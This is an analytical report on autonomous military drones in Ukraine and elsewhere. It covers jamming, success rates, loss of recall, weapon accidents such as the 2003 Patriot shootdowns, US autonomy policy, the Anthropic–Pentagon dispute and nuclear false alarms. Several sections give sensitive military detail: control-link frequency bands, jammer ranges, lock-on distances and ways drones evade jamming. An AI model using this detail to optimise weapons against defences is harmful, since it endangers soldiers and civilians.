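CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of success from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews then often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study drew on dozens of conversations with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these success rates. CSIS counts terminal guidance as a form of autonomous navigation, so its figures probably describe mainly drones that a pilot flew most of the way.

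In May 2026 Azhnyuk gave Latent Space a similar account of one unit. A soldier with the call sign Grom, whose brigade uses the company's products, reported that terminal guidance alone had raised his success rate from 20% to 71%. He said it had also extended his "kill zone", the area where a drone is almost certain to destroy any enemy who enters, from three kilometres to ten.

Azhnyuk sells these systems, and the two accounts are not fully independent, because CSIS interviewed his company and used its module as a case study. Neither account has a control group of similar crews who flew similar missions in the same weeks without the software. Grom's pilots may have improved in the meantime or faced fewer jammers. Crews may also save guided drones for clear weather and easy targets. Units could also count differently, since one that ignores drones lost on the way to the target will report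 a higher rate than one that counts every launch.

The gain also depends on the skill of the pilots being compared. Frontline operators told CSIS that FPV drone missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A rate of 75% is five times an ordinary crew's 15% but less than twice the 40% midpoint for skilled pilots. Much of the software's value may therefore come from letting an ordinary soldier outperform an expert after training that can take less than a day. This greatly helps an army short of pilots, but it is a separate benefit from resisting jamming.

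Evidence from outside this group is more limited and less favorable. Helsing's drones reportedly scored five hits in 14 launches in Ukraine, or 36%, about the rate a skilled pilot achieves by hand. Molloy estimates that small drones account for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment and about 80% of battlefield casualties. Those shares show that drones are effective, but they include drones with and without autonomy and exclude misses.

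### What the rates mean for a crew

If each drone has a chance *p* of hitting, and the drones succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the reported rates, using the middle of each CSIS range. The last column is simply 1 divided by *p*.

| Reported rate | Chance per drone | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Average drones used per hit |
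|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, without autonomous navigation | 15% | 15 | 6.7 |
| Grom's unit, before terminal guidance | 20% | 11 | 5 |
| CSIS, highly skilled pilots | 40% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Grom's unit, with terminal guidance | 71% | 2 | 1.4 |
| CSIS, with autonomous navigation | 75% | 2 | 1.3 |

At a success rate of about 12%, hitting a target would take eight or nine drones on average. CSIS's figures for drones per target therefore follow from its success rates and are not independent evidence.

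Even if the reported gains are greatly overstated, the software is probably worth buying. CSIS puts the price of Azhnyuk's module at 50 to 100 dollars. A 100-dollar module raises the cost of a 400-dollar drone by a quarter, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the success rate from 20% to above 25%. Yet in 2024 Ukraine began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By 2026 Azhnyuk's companies were supplying cameras and autonomy modules to more than 200 drone makers.

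The assumption that drones fail independently is doubtful, because jamming can stop many of them at once. Suppose strong jammers protect 80% of targets and stop every radio-controlled drone, while three-quarters of drones hit the other 20% of targets. The average success rate is then 15%, as in the first row of the table. But sending 15 drones at a target chosen at random gives only about a 20% chance of a hit, because a jammer that stops the first drone also stops the other 14. Guided drones can also fail together, for example in fog or when a decoy fools every copy of the same software.

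A hit also does not always destroy the target. According to CSIS, operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that a guided drone will probably strike the tank or trench but perhaps not its most vulnerable point. Drones that hit 75% of the time destroy more per launch than an ordinary crew that hits 15% of the time, unless their hits are less than a fifth as likely to be fatal as the crew's. They lose their advantage over a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time once their hits are about half as likely to be fatal as the pilot's, which is a real possibility against a heavily armoured tank.

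### How much of the gain is due to jamming

CSIS gives four main reasons FPV attacks fail: pilot error, electronic warfare, the radio horizon and moving targets. The pilot controls every movement by hand and sees the picture two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres. Azhnyuk adds mechanical faults, warheads that fail to explode and pilots who get lost. Software on the drone removes the delay and the effect of losing the signal at the end of the flight, whether or not the enemy is jamming.

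Grom's figures give a rough idea of where the drones failed. Out of 100 drones, 80 used to fail, and terminal guidance saved 51 of them. Since the software takes over about 500 metres from the target, those 51 must have been failing after they got that close. That fits the portable jammers CSIS describes, which protect a valuable target out to 200 or 300 metres, but not a jammer that cuts the link more than two kilometres out, as in the earlier radio example, because the pilot would never have reached the lock-on point.

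Grom's unit therefore probably operated mostly where jamming was weak or absent. Molloy found that jamming along the front is too sparse to cover all the frequencies drones use. Where jamming is stronger, the same software would save fewer drones. Locking on from farther away would help, and CSIS reports that the range at which software recognises targets has increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, or two in ideal conditions.

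Comparing fibre-optic drones with software-guided ones on the same stretch of front could separate the causes. A cable removes jamming and the radio horizon but leaves the pilot's mistakes, so any difference in results would show what the software adds. Latent Space's hosts asked Azhnyuk what share of FPV damage each type causes, and he said he knew but would not disclose it. Crews' choices suggest that software guidance has no decisive advantage, since the National Guard was using cable for 70% of its drones in September, according to Vivdych.

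Some pilots use autonomy to get past the jamming and then take over again. VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, has a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while the signal is bad, so it can fly through a jammed area. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a 60 km wide strip of electronic warfare along the Russian border. An industry representative told CSIS that some of them navigate it by comparing the ground with stored maps. But the Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still relies mainly on a person for the final approach.

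Other successes are hard to credit to autonomy alone. In 2024 the American company Shield AI successfully tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft against seven powerful jammers at a range in Ukraine. On a later flight the aircraft went 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then hit with rockets. It carried software for navigating without satellites, but the company had also been using frequency hopping and stronger radio links to resist jamming.

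### Kyiv under two jamming screens

The fighting over Kyiv comes closest to a field test of the claim about jamming, because Ukraine blocked one kind of guidance at a time. Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, described the sequence in a post that 24 Kanal reported on 3 December 2026. Ukraine first jammed satellite navigation over the capital. Russia responded by steering its Shaheds by radio, and hit bridges, warehouses and factories.

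The radio link relied on a mesh network, in which drones and other radios relay each other's messages. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reports that, in response, every major Ukrainian maker of jamming equipment worked around the clock, and within a few weeks crews were installing antennas at hundreds of sites across Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov, this second jamming screen forced the Russians to pause and modify their drones.

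On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) lists damage to four apartment buildings, an educational institution, the National Opera, the German Embassy and 37 vehicles. The attack killed nine people and injured 47, or 49 by UNITED24 Media's count. Beskrestnov described this attack as practically "at random".

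The drones got through, which supports the claim about jamming. Beskrestnov says a Shahed that loses its guidance signals circles over the city and its suburbs searching for one, which makes it much easier for air defences to shoot down. Russia's new optical navigation system, Susanin, needs no signal, so the drone can keep going. Autonomy restored Russia's ability to attack the city and left defenders less time to shoot the drones down.

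The same case weakens the claim that autonomy keeps a drone accurate. Beskrestnov calls Susanin inaccurate and immature. If camera navigation also fails, the drone continues from its last satellite fix using a compass, an altimeter and inertial sensors. Its position error then grows with every kilometre, and an error of a couple of hundred metres is enough to miss a bridge and hit the houses beside it. Russian operators had been hitting bridges and warehouses when they controlled the drones by radio.

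Beskrestnov's account needs some caution, because he speaks of the screens as something "we" built and so has a reason to stress how well they work. He also attributes the hits on buildings at the edge of the city to Russian programming errors during the descent, not to jamming. Nobody has published the coordinates the Russians entered, so outsiders cannot work out how far off target the drones were or whether Russia meant to attack the historic centre.

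It is also unclear whether the drones chose their own targets. NV writes that jamming forces them to select targets with onboard systems. Shaheds that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, according to NV, but Russia used a different program that day. The description of Susanin suggests a simpler drone that flies toward a point fixed before launch and misses it. Under the US definition, a drone that chose its own targets would be an autonomous weapon system, in this case flying over a city of millions, while the simpler drone would be closer to an inaccurate cruise missile.

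### Small swarms and larger groups

Real swarms have reached the battlefield, but only in small numbers. In 2025, CSIS found only small experiments. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms*, an opinion article from August 2026, judged that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army yet had autonomous swarms at scale. There is no public evidence that Russian Shaheds redistribute targets among themselves after losses, although the decoys that relay their radio signals could become one component of a swarm.

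Ukraine has used more coordinated drones in smaller groups. With Styx, a system made by Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and target area. The drones can then divide scouting and attack among themselves, change their routes and respond to losses. Militarnyi reports that combat deployments involve three, eight or 25 systems. It gives no success rates and doesn't describe how Styx performs under heavy jamming. The American and Chinese tests used far larger groups, but not under fire.

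On 6 November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described a system that seems closer to everyday use (*Multi-drone control*, 2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans a route for each drone that avoids collisions with the others. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control of each only in the final minutes.

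Such a system mainly reduces the number of pilots needed. If a flight lasts 30 minutes and the operator steers for only the last three, one person could in principle handle ten drones launched at three-minute intervals. The ministry does not describe the drones as adjusting to one another, so this is central control of a group, not a swarm in the strict sense.

A strong enough jammer can still reach the drones' receiver, although the ministry says that flying without GPS leaves them "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. In the same announcement, it credits "secure communications" with keeping them on course under jamming. The drones need the receiver most at the end, when the operator takes over.

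The evidence of success comes from cargo flights. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The system could do much worse in attacks, because an attack drone ends its flight near an enemy who may be running a jammer, while a cargo drone ends its flight at a friendly position. Terminal guidance could reduce this problem by replacing the pilot for the last stretch.

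Militarnyi also describes an intermediate method, in which drones follow a synchronised plan without exchanging messages. Such a raid may look like a swarm from the ground, but if defenders shoot one drone down, no other takes over its task.

### Is full autonomy already in use?

Azhnyuk told Latent Space that full autonomy "is happening as we speak". A year earlier CSIS had concluded that autonomy was "not yet present" on the battlefield, although its interviewees were already using terminal guidance. They disagree partly because they define autonomy differently. CSIS counted a system as autonomous only if it could reach its goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. Azhnyuk means a bomber drone that takes off, finds its way to an area a soldier has marked, detects the enemy there, drops its bomb and flies home.

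Part of the difference is also due to timing, because when CSIS interviewed Azhnyuk's company, autonomous bombing was still in laboratory tests and automatic targeting was also being tested. Both may have reached the front since. His figures for the benefits still look too high. He said full autonomy multiplies the mission success rate by ten, which is possible only for a crew that succeeds no more than 10% of the time. Raising Grom's original 20% to 100% would be only a fivefold improvement.

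Drones have also reportedly attacked people without an operator's decision. InternetUA's summary (2026) of a *New Scientist* article quotes the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi on an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, searched for targets and decided to attack. Ukrainians later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The case is probably real, but the developers inferred the result from these remains, and many other weapons were in use in the area. The technology was not widely used afterwards.

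Gordon (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported in August that Russia had begun using drones run by an experimental AI system that chooses its own target. In October Radio Svoboda (2026), the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, ran the headline "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". A user quoted below it says the AI detects a target from a kilometre away, when the person may not see it at all, and guides the drone with a small square on the screen. This describes software that detects and follows a target, and a person watching the square could still decide whether to attack.

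These reports are consistent because they describe tasks automated on different scales. Drones with terminal guidance are mass-produced. Automatic target detection is spreading, often with a person who can approve or reject the target. Both sides have probably used drones that find and attack targets unsupervised in combat, in experiments and small batches. None of the published success rates clearly applies to these drones, so almost all the evidence that autonomy works under jamming comes from drones whose targets a person had picked.

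### Interceptors, guns and nets

A drone that resists jamming can still be shot down. If guns and interceptors stop 80% of the drones in an attack, software that raises the chance of finding the target from 15% to 75% still increases the overall hit rate fivefold, as before, but only from 3% to 15%.

Ukraine increasingly uses drones to intercept other drones. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that his group's interceptor, Zero, reaches 326 km/h, compared with about 220 km/h for a cruising Shahed and 280 km/h in a faster phase of its flight. Starting 5 km behind a cruising Shahed, Zero would need nearly three minutes and 15 km to catch it. If the Shahed were flying at 280 km/h, the chase would take six and a half minutes and 35 km. An interceptor cannot catch a faster jet drone from behind, so it has to meet it head-on, which leaves much less time to aim.

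Beskrestnov says the jet drones also cross Ukraine at 5,000 to 8,000 metres, out of reach of most of the expensive foreign anti-aircraft missiles. Ukrainian aircraft attack them there but cannot shoot down every one. The drones dive before reaching Kyiv to avoid radar. By the horizon formula used earlier, a radar 10 metres above flat ground could detect a drone at 6,000 metres from more than 300 km away, but one at 100 metres from only 54 km. Once the drones are low over the city, shooting them down endangers the people below.

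InternetUA reports that thousands of soldiers help defend the capital, including pilots, missile crews, jamming specialists and operators of interceptor drones. Ukraine makes its own jammers but has to import the missiles that work best against Shaheds. When Russia switches to a guidance system that jammers can't affect, Ukraine has to rely more on those missiles, which are the hardest defence for it to supply. Russia also mixes in cheap decoys, which Militarnyi says use up interceptors even when they carry no warhead.

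The defences over the trenches are cruder, and those discussed on Latent Space include shotguns and fishing nets. A net tangles the propellers or sets off the explosive before it reaches the target, whether a person or software is steering. Terminal guidance may do worse than a pilot against nets, because a pilot with a clear picture can look for a gap, while simple software that keeps the target in the middle of the image flies straight into the mesh.

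### How the jammers adapt

Jamming has also improved, and drone crews have had to change their radios repeatedly. In 2023 most FPV control links used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that covers the wider range has less power for each channel, so defenders need many more jammers than they have. This helps to explain why an interviewee told Molloy that radio-controlled drones were still relevant.

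Some drones avoid military frequencies. Molloy reports that a growing number carry Ukrainian SIM cards, so that an operator can steer them over the mobile phone network. The defender must either let the drone through or cut off phone service for everyone nearby.

Jammers can be useful even when they bring nothing down. The officer called Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its equipment near an undisclosed position. The drones had begun to fly around it, and a longer route uses fuel and shortens their range. But Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones, the commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS. An army can jam more freely if its own drones need fewer signals.

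Defenders can counter terminal guidance by placing jammers farther forward, to break the link before the drone locks on to its target. Over Kyiv, jammers have no signal to disrupt when a drone navigates by camera, but Ukraine cannot switch them off, because Russian operators could then go back to satellite and radio guidance and aim at bridges again.

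## Accidents with automated conventional weapons and the loss of recall

Jamming a drone's control link also blocks the command to stop. A pilot who sees a child beside the target truck can steer an FPV drone into a field, but only while the radio or cable works. Recall, the ability to abort or redirect a weapon after launch, usually depends on the same link. If autonomy lets a drone continue its attack without that link, the drone will also continue when its operator wants to call it off.

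### What the drone does when the link goes dead

Engineers have to decide before launch how a drone will react to losing contact with its operator. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can stop it by jamming. Autonomy therefore protects a drone from jamming only if the drone continues the attack, and then nobody can correct it.

Under the US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, a weapon that has lost contact may continue its attack, but it must break off if it can't keep to the intended time and area. A time limit restricts the danger, because a drone that flies at 30 metres a second and must crash harmlessly after five minutes can't attack anything more than 9 km away.

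A weak form of recall may also remain possible under jamming, because a stop command carries far less data than steering and so tolerates more noise. In the earlier example, the pilot lost control 2.4 km from the jammer. If the stop command needed a thousandth of the data rate, it could get through until the drone was about 100 metres from the jammer, provided no hill blocked the signal. Jamming the command would not stop the attack, since the drone would continue without it. An enemy who forged the command could stop every drone, so the command would need strong authentication.

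Drones in a swarm, unlike lone drones, could relay a stop command from one member to the rest over the short-range links between them. But a person who gets no picture from the drone won't know that something is wrong, and so has no reason to send the command.

### How long a fault runs

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version of the directive, examined this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security. Scharre's main point is that the damage from a failure depends on how long the weapon can keep going wrong before a person steps in. In its simplest form,

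damage ≈ damage per attack × attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops it

up to the point where the weapon runs out of ammunition. When a person must approve each attack, a fault can cause one bad attack before somebody has the chance to notice. A weapon that selects its own targets can repeat the mistake. Scharre also warned that copies of the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas one tired soldier's error usually stays with that soldier.

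A one-way drone has one warhead, so losing recall of one can cause at most one wrong attack. The larger danger is a fault that every drone in a launch shares. The number of drones that nobody can call back is the launch rate multiplied by the flight time. A unit that launches 100 FPV drones an hour on 17-minute flights has about 28 in the air when the first one hits the wrong target, and it can keep the rest on the ground. If an army launches 100 Shahed-type drones an hour at a city 500 km away, it will have launched about 227 before the first arrives, which may be the whole raid.

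### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented accidents involve Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer detects, tracks and classifies incoming objects. Crews can let it fire automatically because a ballistic missile may leave them very little time to respond.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew saw the jet as a symbol on a screen and received no reply to their electronic identification signal. The equipment that would have connected them to their headquarters hadn't arrived, so they couldn't check the classification against a wider picture. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

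Soon afterwards, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and hit it, but nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, a Patriot tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

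Neither fault lasted long. The crews sat beside the controls and could hold back the next missile, but they had no realistic chance to save the aircraft already under attack. In the Tornado's case, a person decided to fire based on a wrong label that they had no good way to question. A working link to a human is therefore much less useful when that human lacks time or independent information.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot units. This gave the system so many opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. The same reasoning applies to Schwartz and Horowitz's comparison, because they expect armed forces to invest in millions of drones.

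### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its intended line and fired towards the soldiers at the neighbouring guns, killing nine and wounding 14. People nearby could see what was happening, but nobody could stop it in time. Accounts differ on whether the gun fired one short burst or kept firing until its magazines were empty.

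South African officials blamed the accident on a mechanical failure and said the crew had been using the gun in manual mode, though early press reports had blamed its software. The accident is therefore poor evidence about machines that choose targets, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite it as a case of a computer out of control. The accident does show how little a nearby human can do when a weapon fires several rounds a second.

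Schwartz and Horowitz use similar civilian examples to warn about nuclear automation. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 with pilots at the controls, and in 2010 automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes. Both cases are equally relevant to drones.

### Boats that stopped and boats that didn't

Recent failures of uncrewed vehicles have been less deadly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software stopped accepting commands during a US Navy exercise off California that May. The software left the boats idling, as it was designed to do in such a case. Crews had to tow them back to shore, and a Navy report warned of a risk to life, since a dark boat adrift is a hazard to other vessels.

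Reuters reported in August 2025 that another test in California had ended in a collision. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly sped up and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error.

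None of these boats attacked anything. Most failures in the 2025 drone trials, such as a crash into an Alaskan hill, also harmed no bystanders. A drone that stops or misses is usually safer than one that picks the wrong target, but the danger depends on what is below the drone. When Shahed-type drones lost their way over Kyiv in December 2026, they hit apartment buildings.

The published record probably understates the failures of weapons that search for targets. Britain and the United States investigated the Patriot shootdowns because the dead were their own airmen. But if a drone without a communications link crosses the Ukrainian front and burns a farmer's van, it sends back no video, and the army that launched it may never learn of the mistake. Few such weapons have been used in combat, so the small number of known accidents is weak evidence that they are safe.

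### Missiles that nobody could call back

Horowitz has a good reply to the worry about recall, which is that armed forces have for decades used weapons they can't recall. He told Schneider that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, including Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself. He also described missiles that home in on radars. The pilot fires at what seems to be an enemy radar, and after some distance the missile switches on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects. Nobody supervises it on the way, so nobody would stop it if the radar turned out to be on the roof of a school or hospital.

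Horowitz thinks this is still much better than the area bombing of the Second World War. A person remains responsible for launching the weapon, as with a bow and arrow. Commanders also have strong reasons to reject unreliable weapons, because their own lives may depend on them.

Azhnyuk compares autonomous drones with artillery shells, which gunners can't control in flight either. When a Latent Space host asked how he could be sure that a drone in fog wouldn't attack the wrong thing, Azhnyuk replied that mortar fire can land half a kilometre off target. He expects that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they will cause more unintended damage than weapons that use it.

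Both comparisons are right about recall but weaker on what happens after launch, because the weapons differ in how long they are beyond recall and how they find what they hit. The table uses the speeds from earlier sections, and the times for shells and missiles are approximate.

| Weapon | Time in which nobody can stop it | How it finds its target |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About a minute | Falls near the point the gunners aimed at |
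| Radar-homing missile | A minute or two | Homes in on radar transmissions |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | 17 seconds from 500 metres | Follows the object the pilot locked on to |
| Fibre-optic drone | None, unless the cable breaks | The pilot steers to impact |
| FPV drone that navigates and searches by itself | 17 minutes over 30 km, plus the search | Attacks what its software recognises as a target |
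| Shahed-type drone without a radio link | Over two hours for 500 km | Flies to a loaded point, or searches |

Shells do not search for targets, so a gunner's error scatters them around the aiming point, with no tendency to land on people. A drone's recognition error takes it to something that resembles a target, such as a tractor or a bus. A drone also covers about 10 square kilometres if it searches for ten minutes at 30 metres a second with a camera that sees a strip 580 metres wide, while a mortar bomb that may land up to 500 metres off target puts about 0.8 square kilometres at risk. The drone will usually attack nothing in that area, and it may well be safer than a mortar where all the vehicles are military, but the danger rises where civilians also drive.

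The comparison with missiles is limited in a similar way. Few civilian objects send out signals like those of an air-defence radar, but a truck carrying shells looks much like one carrying food. The Department of Defense classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. That condition is hard to meet for a drone that arrives and starts searching 17 minutes after launch, because a bus at 60 km/h travels 17 km in that time.

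Terminal guidance passes the test easily. The pilot has seen the target, and the 17 seconds without recall are fewer than for a shell. At the other extreme, a drone that waits in silence beside a road and attacks any vehicle its software recognises is more like a mine than a shell, because a mine also has no operator at the moment it kills. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A drone with a good camera could do better, but that would need to be demonstrated.

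Holding the person who launches a weapon accountable encourages care beforehand, but it cannot stop an attack halfway. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator who receives no picture from a drone cannot see that its target is not military. Commanders can partly compensate by releasing such drones only for a short time and only where they know that civilians have left.

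### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "fully autonomous weapons"

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, openly disagreed over whether AI is reliable enough for this work. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

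The Pentagon insisted that its suppliers allow "all lawful use". Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under a rule meant for foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out of classified systems. Anthropic said it would sue.

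Michael said the military was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy according to the risk. He gave two defensive examples. If a Chinese hypersonic missile left 90 seconds to respond, he argued, a human might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and an automatic interception in space would endanger few people. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile scenario and for a drone swarm, but that he could not foresee every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account and said that military decisions belonged to the government.

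Setting the level of autonomy by risk is sensible and close to how Schwartz and Horowitz treat drones and nuclear weapons. But Michael's examples are limited evidence about attack drones, because interceptors aim at objects already flying towards someone, whereas an autonomous attack drone has to find its target among everything else on the ground. Defensive systems also have accidents. Patriot was defending soldiers against fast-moving threats when it killed three allied airmen, and the airspace over a base is more crowded than outer space.

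Anthropic's objection also has less to do with today's drones than the dispute suggested, because it concerned large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Horowitz agreed with the company that these models are not ready for autonomous weapons, though he complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. He said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build weapons around such models. The drones he described use a much narrower program trained on pictures of specific targets, such as Russian tanks.

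Language models usually run in distant data centres, so a drone that depended on one would need a communications link that an enemy could jam. Horowitz concluded that an AI that works only through the cloud almost by definition cannot power an autonomous weapon. Resistance to jamming is therefore a reason to use small programs that run on the drone itself. These may be easier to test than a language model, but nobody can correct them in flight once the link is lost.

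### The American rules

Until the update appears, the 2023 directive remains the public US rule. Horowitz told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sets conditions and requires a review. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but the directive's text contains no such requirement.

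Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the two rounds of review by senior officials, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones. Michael's laser would probably be exempt if an operator could override it. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. In Ukraine such changes come every few months. An army that followed the rule strictly might send outdated software to the front, but one that counted few changes as substantial might skip necessary reviews.

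The directive excludes unguided shells and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. It therefore probably also excludes a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies to impact. It does cover autonomous drones, so US policy already treats them differently from the shell that Azhnyuk compares them with.

Two U.S. policies are hard to apply to a weapon that nobody can contact in flight. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. Under the White House memorandum that ordered the update, AI systems should be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. With a drone in radio silence, people can do these things only before launch or after it lands or hits something. An army could interpret "system" as the whole fleet and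 correct it by stopping further launches and changing the software, but that would not protect people from the drones already in flight.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defense secretary in a letter a week after the memorandum that a rushed rewrite could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He described operators' ability to terminate a weapon, and the weapon's confinement to a set area, as core features of the existing policy. He also raised the possibility that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into an accident so that a host country would close its bases to American forces. The spoofing and decoy tests described earlier make that plausible, and the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

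According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, while the House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate text.

### The decision in Geneva

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of governments and campaign groups outside the United States want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion at a UN arms conference in Geneva, countries agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. *The Science Diplomat* reported that month that experts had two years to prepare a text and that governments had not decided whether it would be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading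 to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules.

Negotiators could regulate recall without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. They could limit how long and over what area a weapon may search after it loses contact. This would barely affect terminal guidance and would mainly restrict drones that hunt for targets by themselves. Such a limit would be hard to verify, because an army can change the software setting overnight.

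## Automated nuclear launch: false alarms, Dead Hand and a survey experiment

The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide and nothing to check the computer against. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have had a few minutes and more than one source of information, and so far they have rejected every false warning in time. Whether a machine could safely replace them depends partly on how they did so.

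### False alarms from 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely showed a huge Soviet missile strike. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated such a strike, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the fault. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that operators had seen false warnings before, but never one that looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

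Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without him on board. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at three in the morning of about 250 missiles. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

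Gates heard this story from Brzezinski, and it fits poorly with Defense Secretary Harold Brown's official report to Carter, which Odom sent to Brzezinski for forwarding (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that staff began to notice inconsistencies within about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Duty officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes and never convened the higher conference that includes the president. Brown also wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, whereas Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

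Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But Gates estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so an assessment that took nearly six could have come too late.

Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. On 3 June a faulty circuit worth 46 cents turned some of the zeros into twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Satellites and radars again detected no missiles, and according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the displays showed seemingly random numbers instead of a recognisable attack.

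The fault returned three days later. Staff dealt with it at a lower level this time, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews again started their engines. An official history released by the National Security Archive says the circuit had worn out. It adds that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures that month requiring commanders to confirm a computer's warning before moving any forces. Until then, part of the American response had been close to automatic, even though people carried it out.

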